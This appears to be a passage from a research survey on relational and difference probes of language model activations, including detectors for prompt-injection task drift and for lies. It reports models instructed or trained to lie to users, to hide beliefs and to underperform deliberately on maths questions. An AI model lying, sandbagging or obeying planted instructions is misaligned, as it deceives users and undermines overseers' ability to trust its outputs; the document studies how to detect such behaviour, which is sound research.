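
The best results from probing difference vectors come from computer security. When a language model reads a web page or an email for a user, the text may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) call the resulting departure from the user's request task drift. To detect it, they run the model twice, first on the request alone and then on the request plus the document. Both prompts end with the same sentence asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. They subtract the last token's activation in the first run from its activation in the second and fit a logistic regression to the difference.

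The planted instructions in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, while those in the test data included jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. The AUROC was at least 0.994 at the best layer shown for each of six models. On a harder private dataset with long documents and several languages, the probe for Phi-3 14B scored 0.934, compared with 0.959 for a commercial classifier. Retraining on similar data raised the probe's score to 0.989.

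To check that the probe wasn't just detecting questions, Abdelnabi and colleagues compared direct instructions, such as "please answer: what's the capital of France?", with the same questions worked naturally into the text. On Phi-3 3.8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.618 at layer 0 and 0.577 at layer 7, but at least 0.989 at layers 15, 23 and 31. The early layers seem to carry little more than the presence of a question, while the later ones seem to distinguish a question the model is told to answer from one that merely appears in the text.

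It is less clear what the difference represents. Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a small network that maps each activation to a new vector, and measured the distance between the vectors from the two runs. This distance was about the same whether or not the model carried out the planted instruction, so it doesn't measure obedience. But it did vary with how the model was likely to treat the text. When they asked Mixtral to summarise conversations and told it more and more firmly to ignore any instructions inside, the average distance fell from 1.15 to 0.54, about the level for clean text. They leave open whether the activations reflect the meaning of the task or something more structural, such as where instructions occur.

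Their main results also don't show that subtraction was necessary, because they include no probe on the second activation alone. For a given request, the first activation is the same whatever document follows. With fixed weights, subtracting it shifts every document's score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Any benefit would come from putting different requests on a common scale, so that one cut-off works for all of them. That would be useful in practice, but subtraction would then be correcting for context more than comparing the content of the two activations.

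### Relations as a fixed offset

A stronger hypothesis is that a relation adds the same vector r to every item, so that y ≈ x + r. In the classic example from word vectors, king − man + woman is close to queen.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, found such a vector in small transformers trained on invented facts. The items fall into two groups with the same internal relations, so each item in one group has a counterpart in the other. A special token, f, marks a request for the counterpart. As the models learned to name counterparts they had not seen in training, the difference vector from an item to its counterpart aligned more and more closely with f's vector.

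Minegishi and colleagues also fitted a bilinear probe to the item vectors to predict whether two items stand in a given relation, and it reached 81.1% accuracy. They report neither a chance level nor a difference probe on the same pairs, so this figure doesn't show which form is better. It is more informative that the probe's matrix W interacted less and less with f over training, by a measure that fell from 0.624 to 0.108. If Wf and Wᵀf were both zero, then

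(x + f)ᵀW(y + f) = xᵀWy

and replacing two items with their counterparts would leave their relation unchanged, as the task requires. An additive direction for one relation can therefore coexist with a bilinear form for others.

The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the sum of squared distances between counterparts fell in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose, but this does not show that a single offset connects them all. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational.

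A fixed offset also can't represent a one-to-many relation well unless the vectors of the related items nearly coincide, because it maps x to a single point. Consistent with this, *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that among the encyclopedic relations in a set of 40 word relations, one-to-many relations were harder to approximate linearly than nearly one-to-one ones. The bilinear probe that Cao and colleagues used avoids this problem because each word defines a plane, and its related words only have to lie on the same side of it. A nonzero offset can't represent a symmetric relation, since y = x + r and x = y + r together imply r = 0.

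### Known relations and unrelated pairs

The main evidence against difference probes comes from older word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova and colleagues trained a linear classifier on differences to tell nine relations apart, including part–whole, singular–plural and present–past. Its average F-score was 0.97, but every test pair had one of the nine relations, so the classifier never had to reject a pair.

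They then trained a separate classifier for each relation and added an equal number of random word pairs to the test data. For part–whole, recall was 0.96 but precision was only 0.13, so about seven in eight accepted pairs were wrong. The present–past classifier accepted "turn" and "took", which have the right tenses but are forms of different verbs.

Adding two kinds of negative example to the training data substantially improved precision, though recall fell. The negatives were related pairs in reverse order and pairs whose second word was replaced with one from another pair in the same relation. Part–whole precision rose to 0.95, while recall fell to 0.84. For collective nouns, such as "army" for ants, precision rose from 0.43 to 0.97, but recall fell from 0.74 to 0.41.

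Adding the second kind of negative would not have fixed a linear probe, because a linear probe scores each word separately and can't check whether the two match. The separate classifiers were nonlinear, so they could use the size of the difference that remains after accounting for the relation. For example, if the first coordinate is a verb's meaning and the second its tense, "know" minus "knew" might be (0, 2) and "turn" minus "took" (4, 2). A linear probe that reads tense gives 2 for both pairs. The squared distance with an offset, ‖x + r − y‖², gives 0 for the first pair and 16 for the second when r = (0, −2). When the relation is a fixed offset, this distance is a better probe than a linear one on x − y.

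### Order, matching and squares

The order of subtraction should follow the roles of the two activations, such as belief minus assertion or after minus before. It must never depend on the label, or the probe can classify pairs from the order alone. For a directed relation, the negatives should include reversed pairs. A symmetric relation has no natural order, and including each pair in both orders with the same label pushes the weights of a linear probe towards zero, because w·(x − y) and w·(y − x) are opposites, so the probe has to square the difference instead.

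The two prompts should match as closely as possible in wording, final token and length, and both activations should come from the same layer. In the training data of Abdelnabi and colleagues, planted instructions made documents longer, so they added longer documents to the test data to rule out length as a cue. Subtracting the average difference removes an unwanted difference that is the same in every pair, but if the unwanted difference varies with the label, normalisation can't separate it from the relation. All versions of an item should go in either the training data or the test data, not both. Goel and colleagues repeated their analysis with this restriction, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.003.

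A signed score suits questions of order, but either sign can indicate a mismatch between belief and assertion, so a probe for mismatch should take the absolute value or the square. Any constant offset must first be removed by subtracting the average difference over honest pairs. In the table above, the third coordinate is 2 or −2 for the lies and 0 for honest answers. If the probe's direction also picked up a constant 3, the readings would be 5 and 1 for the lies and 3 for honest answers. Their squares would be 25, 1 and 9, so honest answers would again fall between the two kinds of lie.

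The projection should come before the absolute value or square. Taking the absolute value of each entry in x − y turns the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) into the same vector, even though they are perpendicular and may represent unrelated things. Projecting onto w = (1, 1) first and then squaring gives 4 for (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1). The squared projection is a distance probe whose matrix has a single row, w.

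## Checking that the probe reads a relation the model holds

A probe that multiplies two activations can compute a relation that the model never computed. Suppose a language model processes "Paris is in France" and "The Nile is in Asia" in separate conversations, and its activation for each statement represents whether that statement is true. A rank-1 bilinear probe can then detect that the statements differ in truth value. The model never processed them together, so the probe must have made the comparison.

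If both activations come from a single run, the model could have compared the two terms itself, but the probe's accuracy shows only that both terms are available in the activations. When each term makes sense on its own, as a truth value does, one can refit the probe to pairs of activations from separate runs, where the model could not have compared them. If the probe is just as accurate on those pairs, its accuracy on single runs is no evidence that the model compares the terms.

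Leaving products out of the probe's formula doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a hidden layer can compute them. Arthanari, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Contextual Representations for Dependency Relations*, trained classifiers with one hidden layer to detect whether two words are linked in a parse tree. The most accurate of six versions, at 95.4%, received only the words' vectors and relative position, joined end to end.

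A probe can extract much more information from a representation than the model uses. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) estimate how much information one component of a network could extract from its input by giving the probe exactly that component's form. Their probe scores each pair of words with the query–key product of an attention head, (Kx)ᵀ(Qy), and turns the scores into probabilities for whole parse trees. They estimate that an average English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from layer 7 of BERT, so an attention head could in principle extract most of this information. But when they put the attention weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula, no head came close to producing parse trees. Different heads may still use different parts of the tree.

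### One-sided probes and shuffled partners

The easiest check is to fit one probe to x alone and another to y alone. If either performs nearly as well as the full probe, that representation alone is enough to predict the label, as happens when every lie in an honesty dataset is also a false statement.

In 2015, Omer Levy and colleagues ran this check on word pairs such as "cat" and "animal" in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* They trained linear classifiers on several datasets, using the two word vectors concatenated, their difference, or one vector alone. They also tested with training and test pairs that had no words in common, so that memorising words would not help. A classifier given only the second word's vector did almost as well as one given both. It had learned which vectors are typical of category names, so it could recognise new category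 names without using the first word.

Levy and colleagues then swapped partners between true pairs, which would turn "cat–animal" and "hammer–tool" into "cat–tool" and "hammer–animal". Each word keeps its usual role, so a probe that reads only roles will accept the swapped pairs, while one that reads the relation should reject them. The classifiers accepted the swapped pairs nearly as often as the true ones.

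An additive probe, f(x) + g(y), can beat both one-sided probes without ever matching the two words. Comparing the full probe with the one-sided probes doesn't rule out this failure, but exchanging partners between pairs can detect it. The full probe should therefore beat an additive probe too.

With activations taken in context, a probe on y alone may also succeed because attention has brought information about x into y's activation, and the model may already have compared the two. To rule out success based only on y's own value, one can balance the data so that each value of y occurs equally often with each label. Reading y's value then gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a higher score means that the activation contains information beyond that value.

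Researchers can also shuffle partners before fitting, to see how the method scores when the pairing carries no information. Arthanari and colleagues did this with two vectors for each word, one summarising the sentence up to that word and the other summarising it from that word on. A linear regression predicting one vector from the other explained 32.4% of the variance for true partners and 2.8% for shuffled ones, so nearly all of the fit depended on the pairing.

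### New items as well as new pairs

A random split of pairs usually puts the same items in both the training and test data. If "cat–animal", "dog–animal" and "horse–animal" are all positive training pairs, a probe can accept "cow–animal" because it has memorised the word "animal". Splitting the items before forming the pairs stops this lexical memorisation from raising the test score, because the test words are new. A probe can still use a general sense of what category names look like, which does help with new words.

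Holding out only one member of each pair isn't enough. Cao and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Ravichander and colleagues probed BERT for the relation between a word and its category, using a small network and 576 test pairs. Accuracy was above 0.90 when the category name was new but the other word had appeared in training. When both words were new, it fell below 0.60, close to chance.

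Pairs can also leak information in combination. Cao and colleagues give the example of a relation that passes along a chain. A robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a robin is an animal. A probe trained on all three kinds of pair may handle the indirect ones even if the activations don't encode the chain. They argue that a test of whether the activations encode it should use only direct pairs for training.

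For statements, paraphrases, negations and both possible answers to one question all count as the same item.

### Simpler comparisons and untrained networks

The next baseline, read-then-compare, reads a property from each representation separately and compares the two with a fixed rule. If it matches the bilinear probe, there is no reason to conclude that the model represents the relation rather than just the two properties. If the bilinear probe does better, it may only have found better features than the ones the researchers labelled, so beating a weak baseline proves little.

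Fitting the same probe to a network with random weights can show how much of the score depends on what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang did this for ELMo, using a bilinear probe that picks out each word's head in the sentence. The probe was right 89.7% of the time on the first trained layer, 84.5% on the second, and 79.9% on an untrained layer that received ELMo's ordinary word vectors. The second trained layer therefore improved on the untrained one by only 4.6 points.

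An untrained network differs from a trained one in almost every respect, so it is more informative to compare networks that differ mainly in whether they can use the relation. The family-relation models in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* come close to this. All of them had learned the training facts, but the bilinear probe did well only on those without the reversal curse. The probe had the same capacity in both groups, so capacity can't explain the difference.

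### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's random attachment rules are an example of what they call a control task. Each word in the vocabulary always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its rule. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

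and obtained these results on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real links (%) | Random rules (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, rank 1,000 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear, with weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| One hidden layer, with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
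| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training, made the bilinear probe much more selective but barely affected the network with one hidden layer. Weight decay worked better for that network, raising its selectivity by almost seven points while lowering its score on real links by less than two points. The paper's text attributes the figure of 16.7 to the default bilinear probe, but its table shows that it belongs to the version with dropout.

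The multilayer probes' higher accuracy on real links is hard to interpret because they were also better at memorising. Memorisation may not explain all of the difference, though. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about syntactic trees is not available to a bilinear function.

Their random rules depend on one word's identity, so they measure memorisation of single items. A control better suited to a relational probe would give every item a random value of +1 or −1 and label each pair by whether the two values differ. A probe could then succeed on new pairs only by remembering both values. If every test item is new, however, accuracy on any such control falls to chance whatever the probe's capacity. Selectivity is therefore most useful where items have to recur, as common words do in ordinary text.

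### How much capacity to allow

Researchers have disagreed since then about whether to limit a probe's capacity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue for always using the most accurate probe available. If the aim is to measure how much information an activation carries about a property, a weaker probe gives a worse estimate. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from the activation encoding the answer.

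Pimentel and colleagues also prove, under a mild assumption, that BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. Different sentences produce different activations, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the sentence and parse it from scratch. The same argument applies to any relation one can work out from the text, including relations the model never computes. The total amount of information therefore can't show what the model has computed. Pimentel and colleagues say the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

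"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (2020) measures gain instead of selectivity. Gain is the information in the activations minus the information left after a transformation removes some of it. When the transformation replaced each activation with a context-free word vector, BERT gave higher estimates than the word vectors for parts of speech in only 5 of 11 languages. For the type of a dependency link, BERT's advantage was at most 12%. For a relational probe, the transformation could delete x. The gain would then be the information that x adds to y, although x might add only information about its own typicality.

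The choice between the two measures may matter little in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared them on part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish and found they agreed closely.

A more serious problem for selectivity is that accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the part-of-speech control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods it tested. Hewitt and Liang's figures imply the opposite effect for dependency links, where their bilinear probe scored about 84% on the control task with the untrained layer and about 78% with ELMo's second layer. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy in their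 2026 survey, which seems reasonable if it isn't treated as a measure of the probe alone.

One can choose capacity more directly by raising the rank step by step (a rank sweep) and measuring accuracy on both the real relation and a control task with random labels at each rank. It is a bad sign if accuracy on the real relation keeps rising only when control accuracy rises too. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, limiting a linear probe to rank 10 reduced accuracy from 97.2% to 97.0% and control accuracy from 71.2% to 64.0%, so most of the removed capacity was unnecessary for tagging.

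Limiting a probe's capacity guards against memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the model or the probe computed the relation. The probe in the Paris and Nile example has rank 1, so it would have little capacity for memorising a large vocabulary. It could score perfectly on new statements and still be computing a relation that the model had not computed.

### New wording and interventions

A probe may learn features of one sentence template, so it should also be tested on new wording. Probes lost much of their lead over simple baselines on the nonsense sentences of Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, which are a severe test of this kind. If accuracy collapses, refitting the probe on the new wording helps find the cause. If the refitted probe succeeds, the information is still present and the original map was too specific. If it fails, the model may not represent the relation in that setting,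 or the new data may be insufficient.

A probe can also fail to transfer across subject matter. According to Cao and colleagues, Proietti and Lenci searched Llama 2 7B for a single direction that separates a whole from its parts, but found one only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

It can help to trace a probe's score back to the words that produced it. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for linear probes that classify relations, dividing each prediction among attention heads and source tokens. The attributions correlated with lexical cues, but token-level analysis suggested these cues were not the main influence on the predictions.

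None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe reads. To test that, one can replace the part of x in the probe's learned subspace with the corresponding part from another item and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the relation predicts. The control, which the same-object ablation lacked, is a change of the same size in a random subspace. If both changes have similar effects, the intervention has probably just damaged the activation.

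Even a specific effect may show only that the model uses one term. Suppose u and v are the two values that the probe multiplies, and r measures the model's behaviour, such as its log-odds of going on to correct itself. Changing u might affect r whether or not the model compares u with v. The test is to change each value separately and then both together, and compute

r(u, v) − r(−u, v) − r(u, −v) + r(−u, −v)

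If u and v affect behaviour independently, their effects cancel and the result is 0. If r contains a term d·uv, the result is 4d·uv. A model that responds to a mismatch should behave differently after either single change but return to its original behaviour after both. The binding matrix of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt comes from a version of this calculation in which the changes are very small. A nonzero result shows that the model combines the two values somewhere after the intervention, but it may not have done so by the probed layer.

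### Positive controls

A probe may fail because the information is absent or because the probe can't read it. A positive control helps distinguish these cases by testing the probe on information the model is known to have. *Before the Choice* reports a null result that looked meaningful until the study added such a control.

The study gave Gemma 4 31B the rules of small mazes and had it choose between two opening moves. The study tested whether the model's activation just before the answer identified a state two steps along the path the model was about to reject. A bilinear probe of rank 8 compared this activation with six candidate labels, each represented by a fixed vector built from its tokens. A pair of matched mazes counted as correct only if the probe was right in both, which independent guesses would achieve 2.8% of the time. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 2.0%, while a baseline that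 used seven features of the text and the model's answer scored 19.5%.

The null result does not show whether the model holds information about the path it rejects, because in follow-up tests this kind of probe could not reliably identify even labels that the prompt explicitly stated, such as the first state after the chosen move. The activations were informative, since linear probes read the model's choice from them with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00. The problem was the fixed label vectors.

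Representing each label by the model's activation on that label raised accuracy on the first chosen state to about 0.96. It also introduced a new shortcut, because those activations already carried information about the maze. Only two states lay at the relevant depth, so a baseline could identify the chosen one and pick the other. This baseline scored 0.818, compared with 0.688 for the probe meant to read the rejected path.

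A redesigned experiment used pairs of mazes in which the candidates' activations were identical but the correct answer switched. Any method that compared only those activations and the model's choice could be right at most half the time. The positive control first reached only 0.399, below the threshold of 0.80 set in advance, so the study treated its chance-level result as inconclusive. The control reached 0.886 with more training data and a layer chosen using the control alone. The probe also identified the continuation of the chosen path 75.6% of the time, but it scored only 52.1% for the rejected path, which was not significantly above chance. That null result is informative, but it is exploratory and applies only to this type of probe and task.

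The study also corrected a statistical error that could affect any dataset of matched pairs. Its original test used 25% as the chance of guessing both members of a pair correctly. But if the correct answer always switches between the two members and the probe's two guesses always differ, that chance is 50%. In a simulation of this case, the original test reported a false success every time. The study switched to scoring each maze separately against a 50% baseline and kept related mazes together in the significance test.

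A suitable positive control for a probe of belief and assertion would be detecting whether an answer contradicts a fact stated in the prompt. If the probe can't do that, its failure to detect lies would be weak evidence about the model.

### Judging a published relational probe

Which checks matter depends on whether the claim is about detecting a relation or about the model's own computation.

| What to look for | Sign of trouble | Matters most for |
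|---|---|---|
| Scores for x alone, y alone and an additive probe | one comes close to the full probe | any positive result |
| True pairs with exchanged partners | the probe still accepts them | any positive result |
| Test pairs in which both items are new | accuracy falls towards chance | any positive result |
| Layer and rank chosen on separate data | the authors chose them on the test set | any positive result |
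| A well-trained read-then-compare baseline | it does as well as the relational probe | claims that the relational form is necessary |
| Control labels and a rank sweep | real and random accuracy rise together | probes with many weights or recurring items |
| New templates and subjects | the lead over baselines disappears | detectors meant for real use |
| An untrained or differently trained network | the score hardly changes | claims about what the model learned |
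| Activations from separate runs, where possible | the score is just as high | claims that the model makes the comparison |
| Interventions on each term and on both | a random subspace has the same effect, or the two effects simply add | claims that the model uses the comparison |
| A positive control | the probe misses information stated in the prompt | null results |

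## Choosing vectors and labels for belief and assertion

No dataset comparable to a treebank records what a language model believes. Anyone fitting a probe for lies has to choose one activation to represent the belief and another to represent the assertion, then use a test to decide what the model believes.

### Positions for belief and assertion

Suppose a model has instructions to lie, and a user asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. The model answers "No". Several activations could stand for each term:

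| Activation | Meant to capture | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| End of a neutral question in a separate conversation | belief | the model may believe something else in the conversation where it lies |
| End of the user's question, before the answer | belief | the model is already preparing its answer |
| End of an earlier turn | belief | the belief may have changed since |
| Answer to a later question about the same fact | belief | the question may create the belief it reports |
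| Answer token | assertion | a probe may read the word or letter instead of its meaning |
| End of the model's turn | assertion | it may mix several claims, and the belief as well |

Measuring the model's belief with a neutral question in a separate conversation keeps the instruction to lie from influencing the measurement. However, Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement, whereas some earlier studies require only that the model hold a contrary belief in some context. Under the stricter definition, the separate measurement is evidence of what the model believes when it makes the statement, but it isn't conclusive.

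A belief label from the first turn is unreliable after the user has suggested an answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) asked models short factual questions and then varied the user's next message. When that message stated a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned a correct answer on 77 of 200 questions, compared with 5 when the user only asked it to answer again. The model's belief may have changed, or it may have just gone along with the user.

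Tran also trained a linear probe to predict whether the first answer was correct, using last-layer activations averaged over the answer's tokens, and then froze it. When the user asked again, the probe's score rose on questions the model got wrong both times. It also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. The score therefore moved with the answer the model kept, although it was meant to track truth. On questions outside the probe's training set, the rise on repeated errors averaged 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result did not hold up on the other four models, and the evidence is correlational, but it is a good reason not to take the belief vector from the answer itself.

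Asking a later question raises a different problem, which Shkolnikov (2026) calls deferred commitment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The question adds new text, so the answer reflects what the model favours after reading the question, which may differ from what it held before. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same activations, so no run could contain a choice the others lacked. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the prompt instead specified number 8 as their secret choice, they gave that number about 99.9% of the probability.

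This objection is strong for secret choices and for a model's reasons, which may not exist until someone asks. It is weaker for facts such as Australia's capital, which a model has usually learned in training. One can test the objection by fitting a probe to activations that precede the later question. If the probe predicts the later answers for new propositions, the information was already available. No probe could do this in the secret-choice game, because the earlier activations are identical in every run.

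The assertion is easier to label than the belief because anyone can read the output, but the token position from which its vector is taken still matters. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out that Llama and Gemma mark the start of the assistant's turn with different numbers of tokens, so the third token before the answer is a different kind of token in each model. In a long reply, the vector should come from the sentence that makes the claim, because averaging over the whole reply mixes the claim with everything else the model said.

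### The two cells most datasets lack

Once the positions are fixed, the labels should cover every combination of belief and assertion. For the proposition "Canberra is the capital of Australia", which is true, the four-cell design looks like this:

| The model believes it | The model's output | Output true? | Mismatch? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | affirms it | yes | no | honest and correct |
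| yes | denies it | no | yes | ordinary lie |
| no | denies it | no | no | false belief, sincerely asserted |
| no | affirms it | yes | yes | false belief, lied about |

Most honesty datasets lack the last two rows. For example, the prompted-lying dataset of Cooney and colleagues pairs each question with one prompt that encourages honesty and another that encourages lying. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This filter gives good evidence that the lies are not mistakes, but it also removes every question where a false belief was detected.

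Adding false propositions gives the dataset all four combinations of belief and assertion, because a model that knows Canberra is Australia's capital will disbelieve "Sydney is the capital". But lies and false statements still coincide, as in the data of von Klinski and colleagues. Separating them requires propositions about which the model has false beliefs.

Ordinary errors are one source of such beliefs. Qwen2.5-7B got 81 of the 200 questions in Tran's main test wrong, then got them wrong again when asked to repeat its answer. Starting a fresh chat corrected none of them, so the errors look stable. But when Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, compared with 62% of those it had answered correctly both times, so many of the errors are probably guesses. A stricter filter would keep only questions on which the model repeats the same wrong answer in several contexts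 and still gives an answer when allowed to abstain.

One can fill the last row by instructing the model to lie about these questions, preferably in yes/no form. A model that believes Australia's capital is Sydney could answer an open question with the lie "Melbourne", which is also false. But if it is asked whether Canberra is the capital, it has to say "yes" to lie, and that answer is true.

The third row is a quick test even without the fourth. If a probe trained on the first two rows also flags sincere errors, it is probably detecting false statements.

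### Perfect aliasing

Even with perfect labels, it can be unclear which term a probe reads. Jayabahu showed this with a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1". The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by associating one letter with one value.

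With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted on the same ally trials use identical labels and are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, so if the shared probe has an AUROC of *a* for the truth, it has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial tested. These are the AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials at the final layer:

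| Model | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying to rivals (three training runs) | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie to rivals | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives rivals the same answer whatever the bit | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The probe that scored 0.006 detects the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994, and the second column shows that the true bit was still linearly readable. The 0.006 therefore does not by itself show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. Since this model always gave the prescribed answer, the probe may equally have been detecting the model's own assertion.

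The probe fitted on both kinds of trial must use something besides the prescribed answer and the user's role, most likely the true bit itself. The truth is the exclusive-or of the answer and the role, and no weighted sum of the two can produce it. The probe also can't be the other one with its sign reversed, because a reversed probe would be right with rivals and wrong with allies.

That may be just a copy of the prompt, which is the most important limit on the result. When Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, a probe fitted on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests the later reading was not a direct copy, but none of the models lied reliably in this version, so the experiment does not reproduce the main result.

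The comparison was also uneven because the probe fitted on both roles had 700 training examples, including labelled lies, while the other had about 350 and no lies. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Jayabahu also did not keep the scores on new ally trials, so we don't know whether one probe works for both roles. The model may not use what the probe reads, since adding the probe's direction to Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

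Refitting probes can be similarly misleading. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B under 14 instructions about lying to rivals. Probes refitted on ally trials under each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single frozen probe ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one instruction, both probes scored perfectly on ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Researchers comparing prompts or training stages should therefore report results from a frozen probe alongside those from refitted ones.

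The game is close to a four-cell design, because each value of the bit occurs with both answers. But if the model always plays correctly, the mismatch label is the same as the user's role, so a probe for lies could score perfectly by detecting the word "rival". A dataset for relational probes should therefore also include honest answers to rivals and lies to allies, or vary the reasons for lying and test on reasons absent from training.

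### Checking what a trained model believes

The secret bit is easy to label because the prompt states it, but it is much harder to establish that fine-tuning has instilled a belief. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Some studies had checked only that the model behaved as intended.

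They therefore trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each with one of seven hidden behaviours. One kind believes that the user is female and acts on it but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions asked in English. For each model, they wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected responses under that prompt, had a second model make small edits to the responses, and fine-tuned the model on the edited responses without the prompt.

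They checked the beliefs in two ways. First, they read the reasoning the model wrote before answering and discarded any response that showed no clear sign of the belief there. This check is not conclusive, because the models had been trained on such reasoning and might produce it by rote. Second, they gave the gender and maths models new tasks that involve the belief only indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. They applied only the first check to the models with the other four behaviours.

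Cooney and colleagues then compared detectors on these models and on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives medians for balanced accuracy:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaged over the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
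| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Log-probabilities of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUROC was still 0.75, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time, so part of its fall in accuracy comes from a badly placed cut-off. Cooney and colleagues had set each probe's cut-off so that 1% of ordinary replies would count as lies.

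To find out whether training caused the drop, they gave untrained models the original system prompts for the gender behaviour. The reply probe and the log-probability detector still did poorly, so this style of lie seems to be hard for them to detect. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning did cause its decline.

A language model that judged the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favours a judge that reads reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has already detected, and undetected lies may be different.

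Using separate checks for labelling and detection reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. For example, researchers can label the belief from the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, then test a probe on only the conversation containing the lie. Cooney and colleagues also recommend avoiding checks that could change the belief. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably doesn't change it, but supplying part of the answer might.

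These results provide little evidence about whether a relational probe would do better, because the test questions cover only two of the four combinations of belief and assertion. The models lie by denying something true, such as that they know the user's gender, and answer honestly by denying something false, such as that they know the user's age. When they answer as intended, they say "no" in both cases, so the belief alone determines the label.

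### Role-play and implanted facts

Using any of these labels assumes that the model has one belief about each proposition. Role-play makes this doubtful. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play historical figures such as Darwin and tested false claims that the figure would have believed, for example that light travels through an invisible aether. They scored the claims with a truth probe, rescaled so that false statements average 0 and true statements average 1 for that model. They also had the model assert each claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often it stood by the claim.

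Prompting, and fine-tuning on answers written in character, changed what the models said but barely changed their truth scores. Such fine-tuning raised Llama 3.3 70B's truth score for the false claims by only 0.05, and the model then defended 14% of them. A more intensive method, which also trains the model on descriptions of itself as the character, raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended 62% of the claims.

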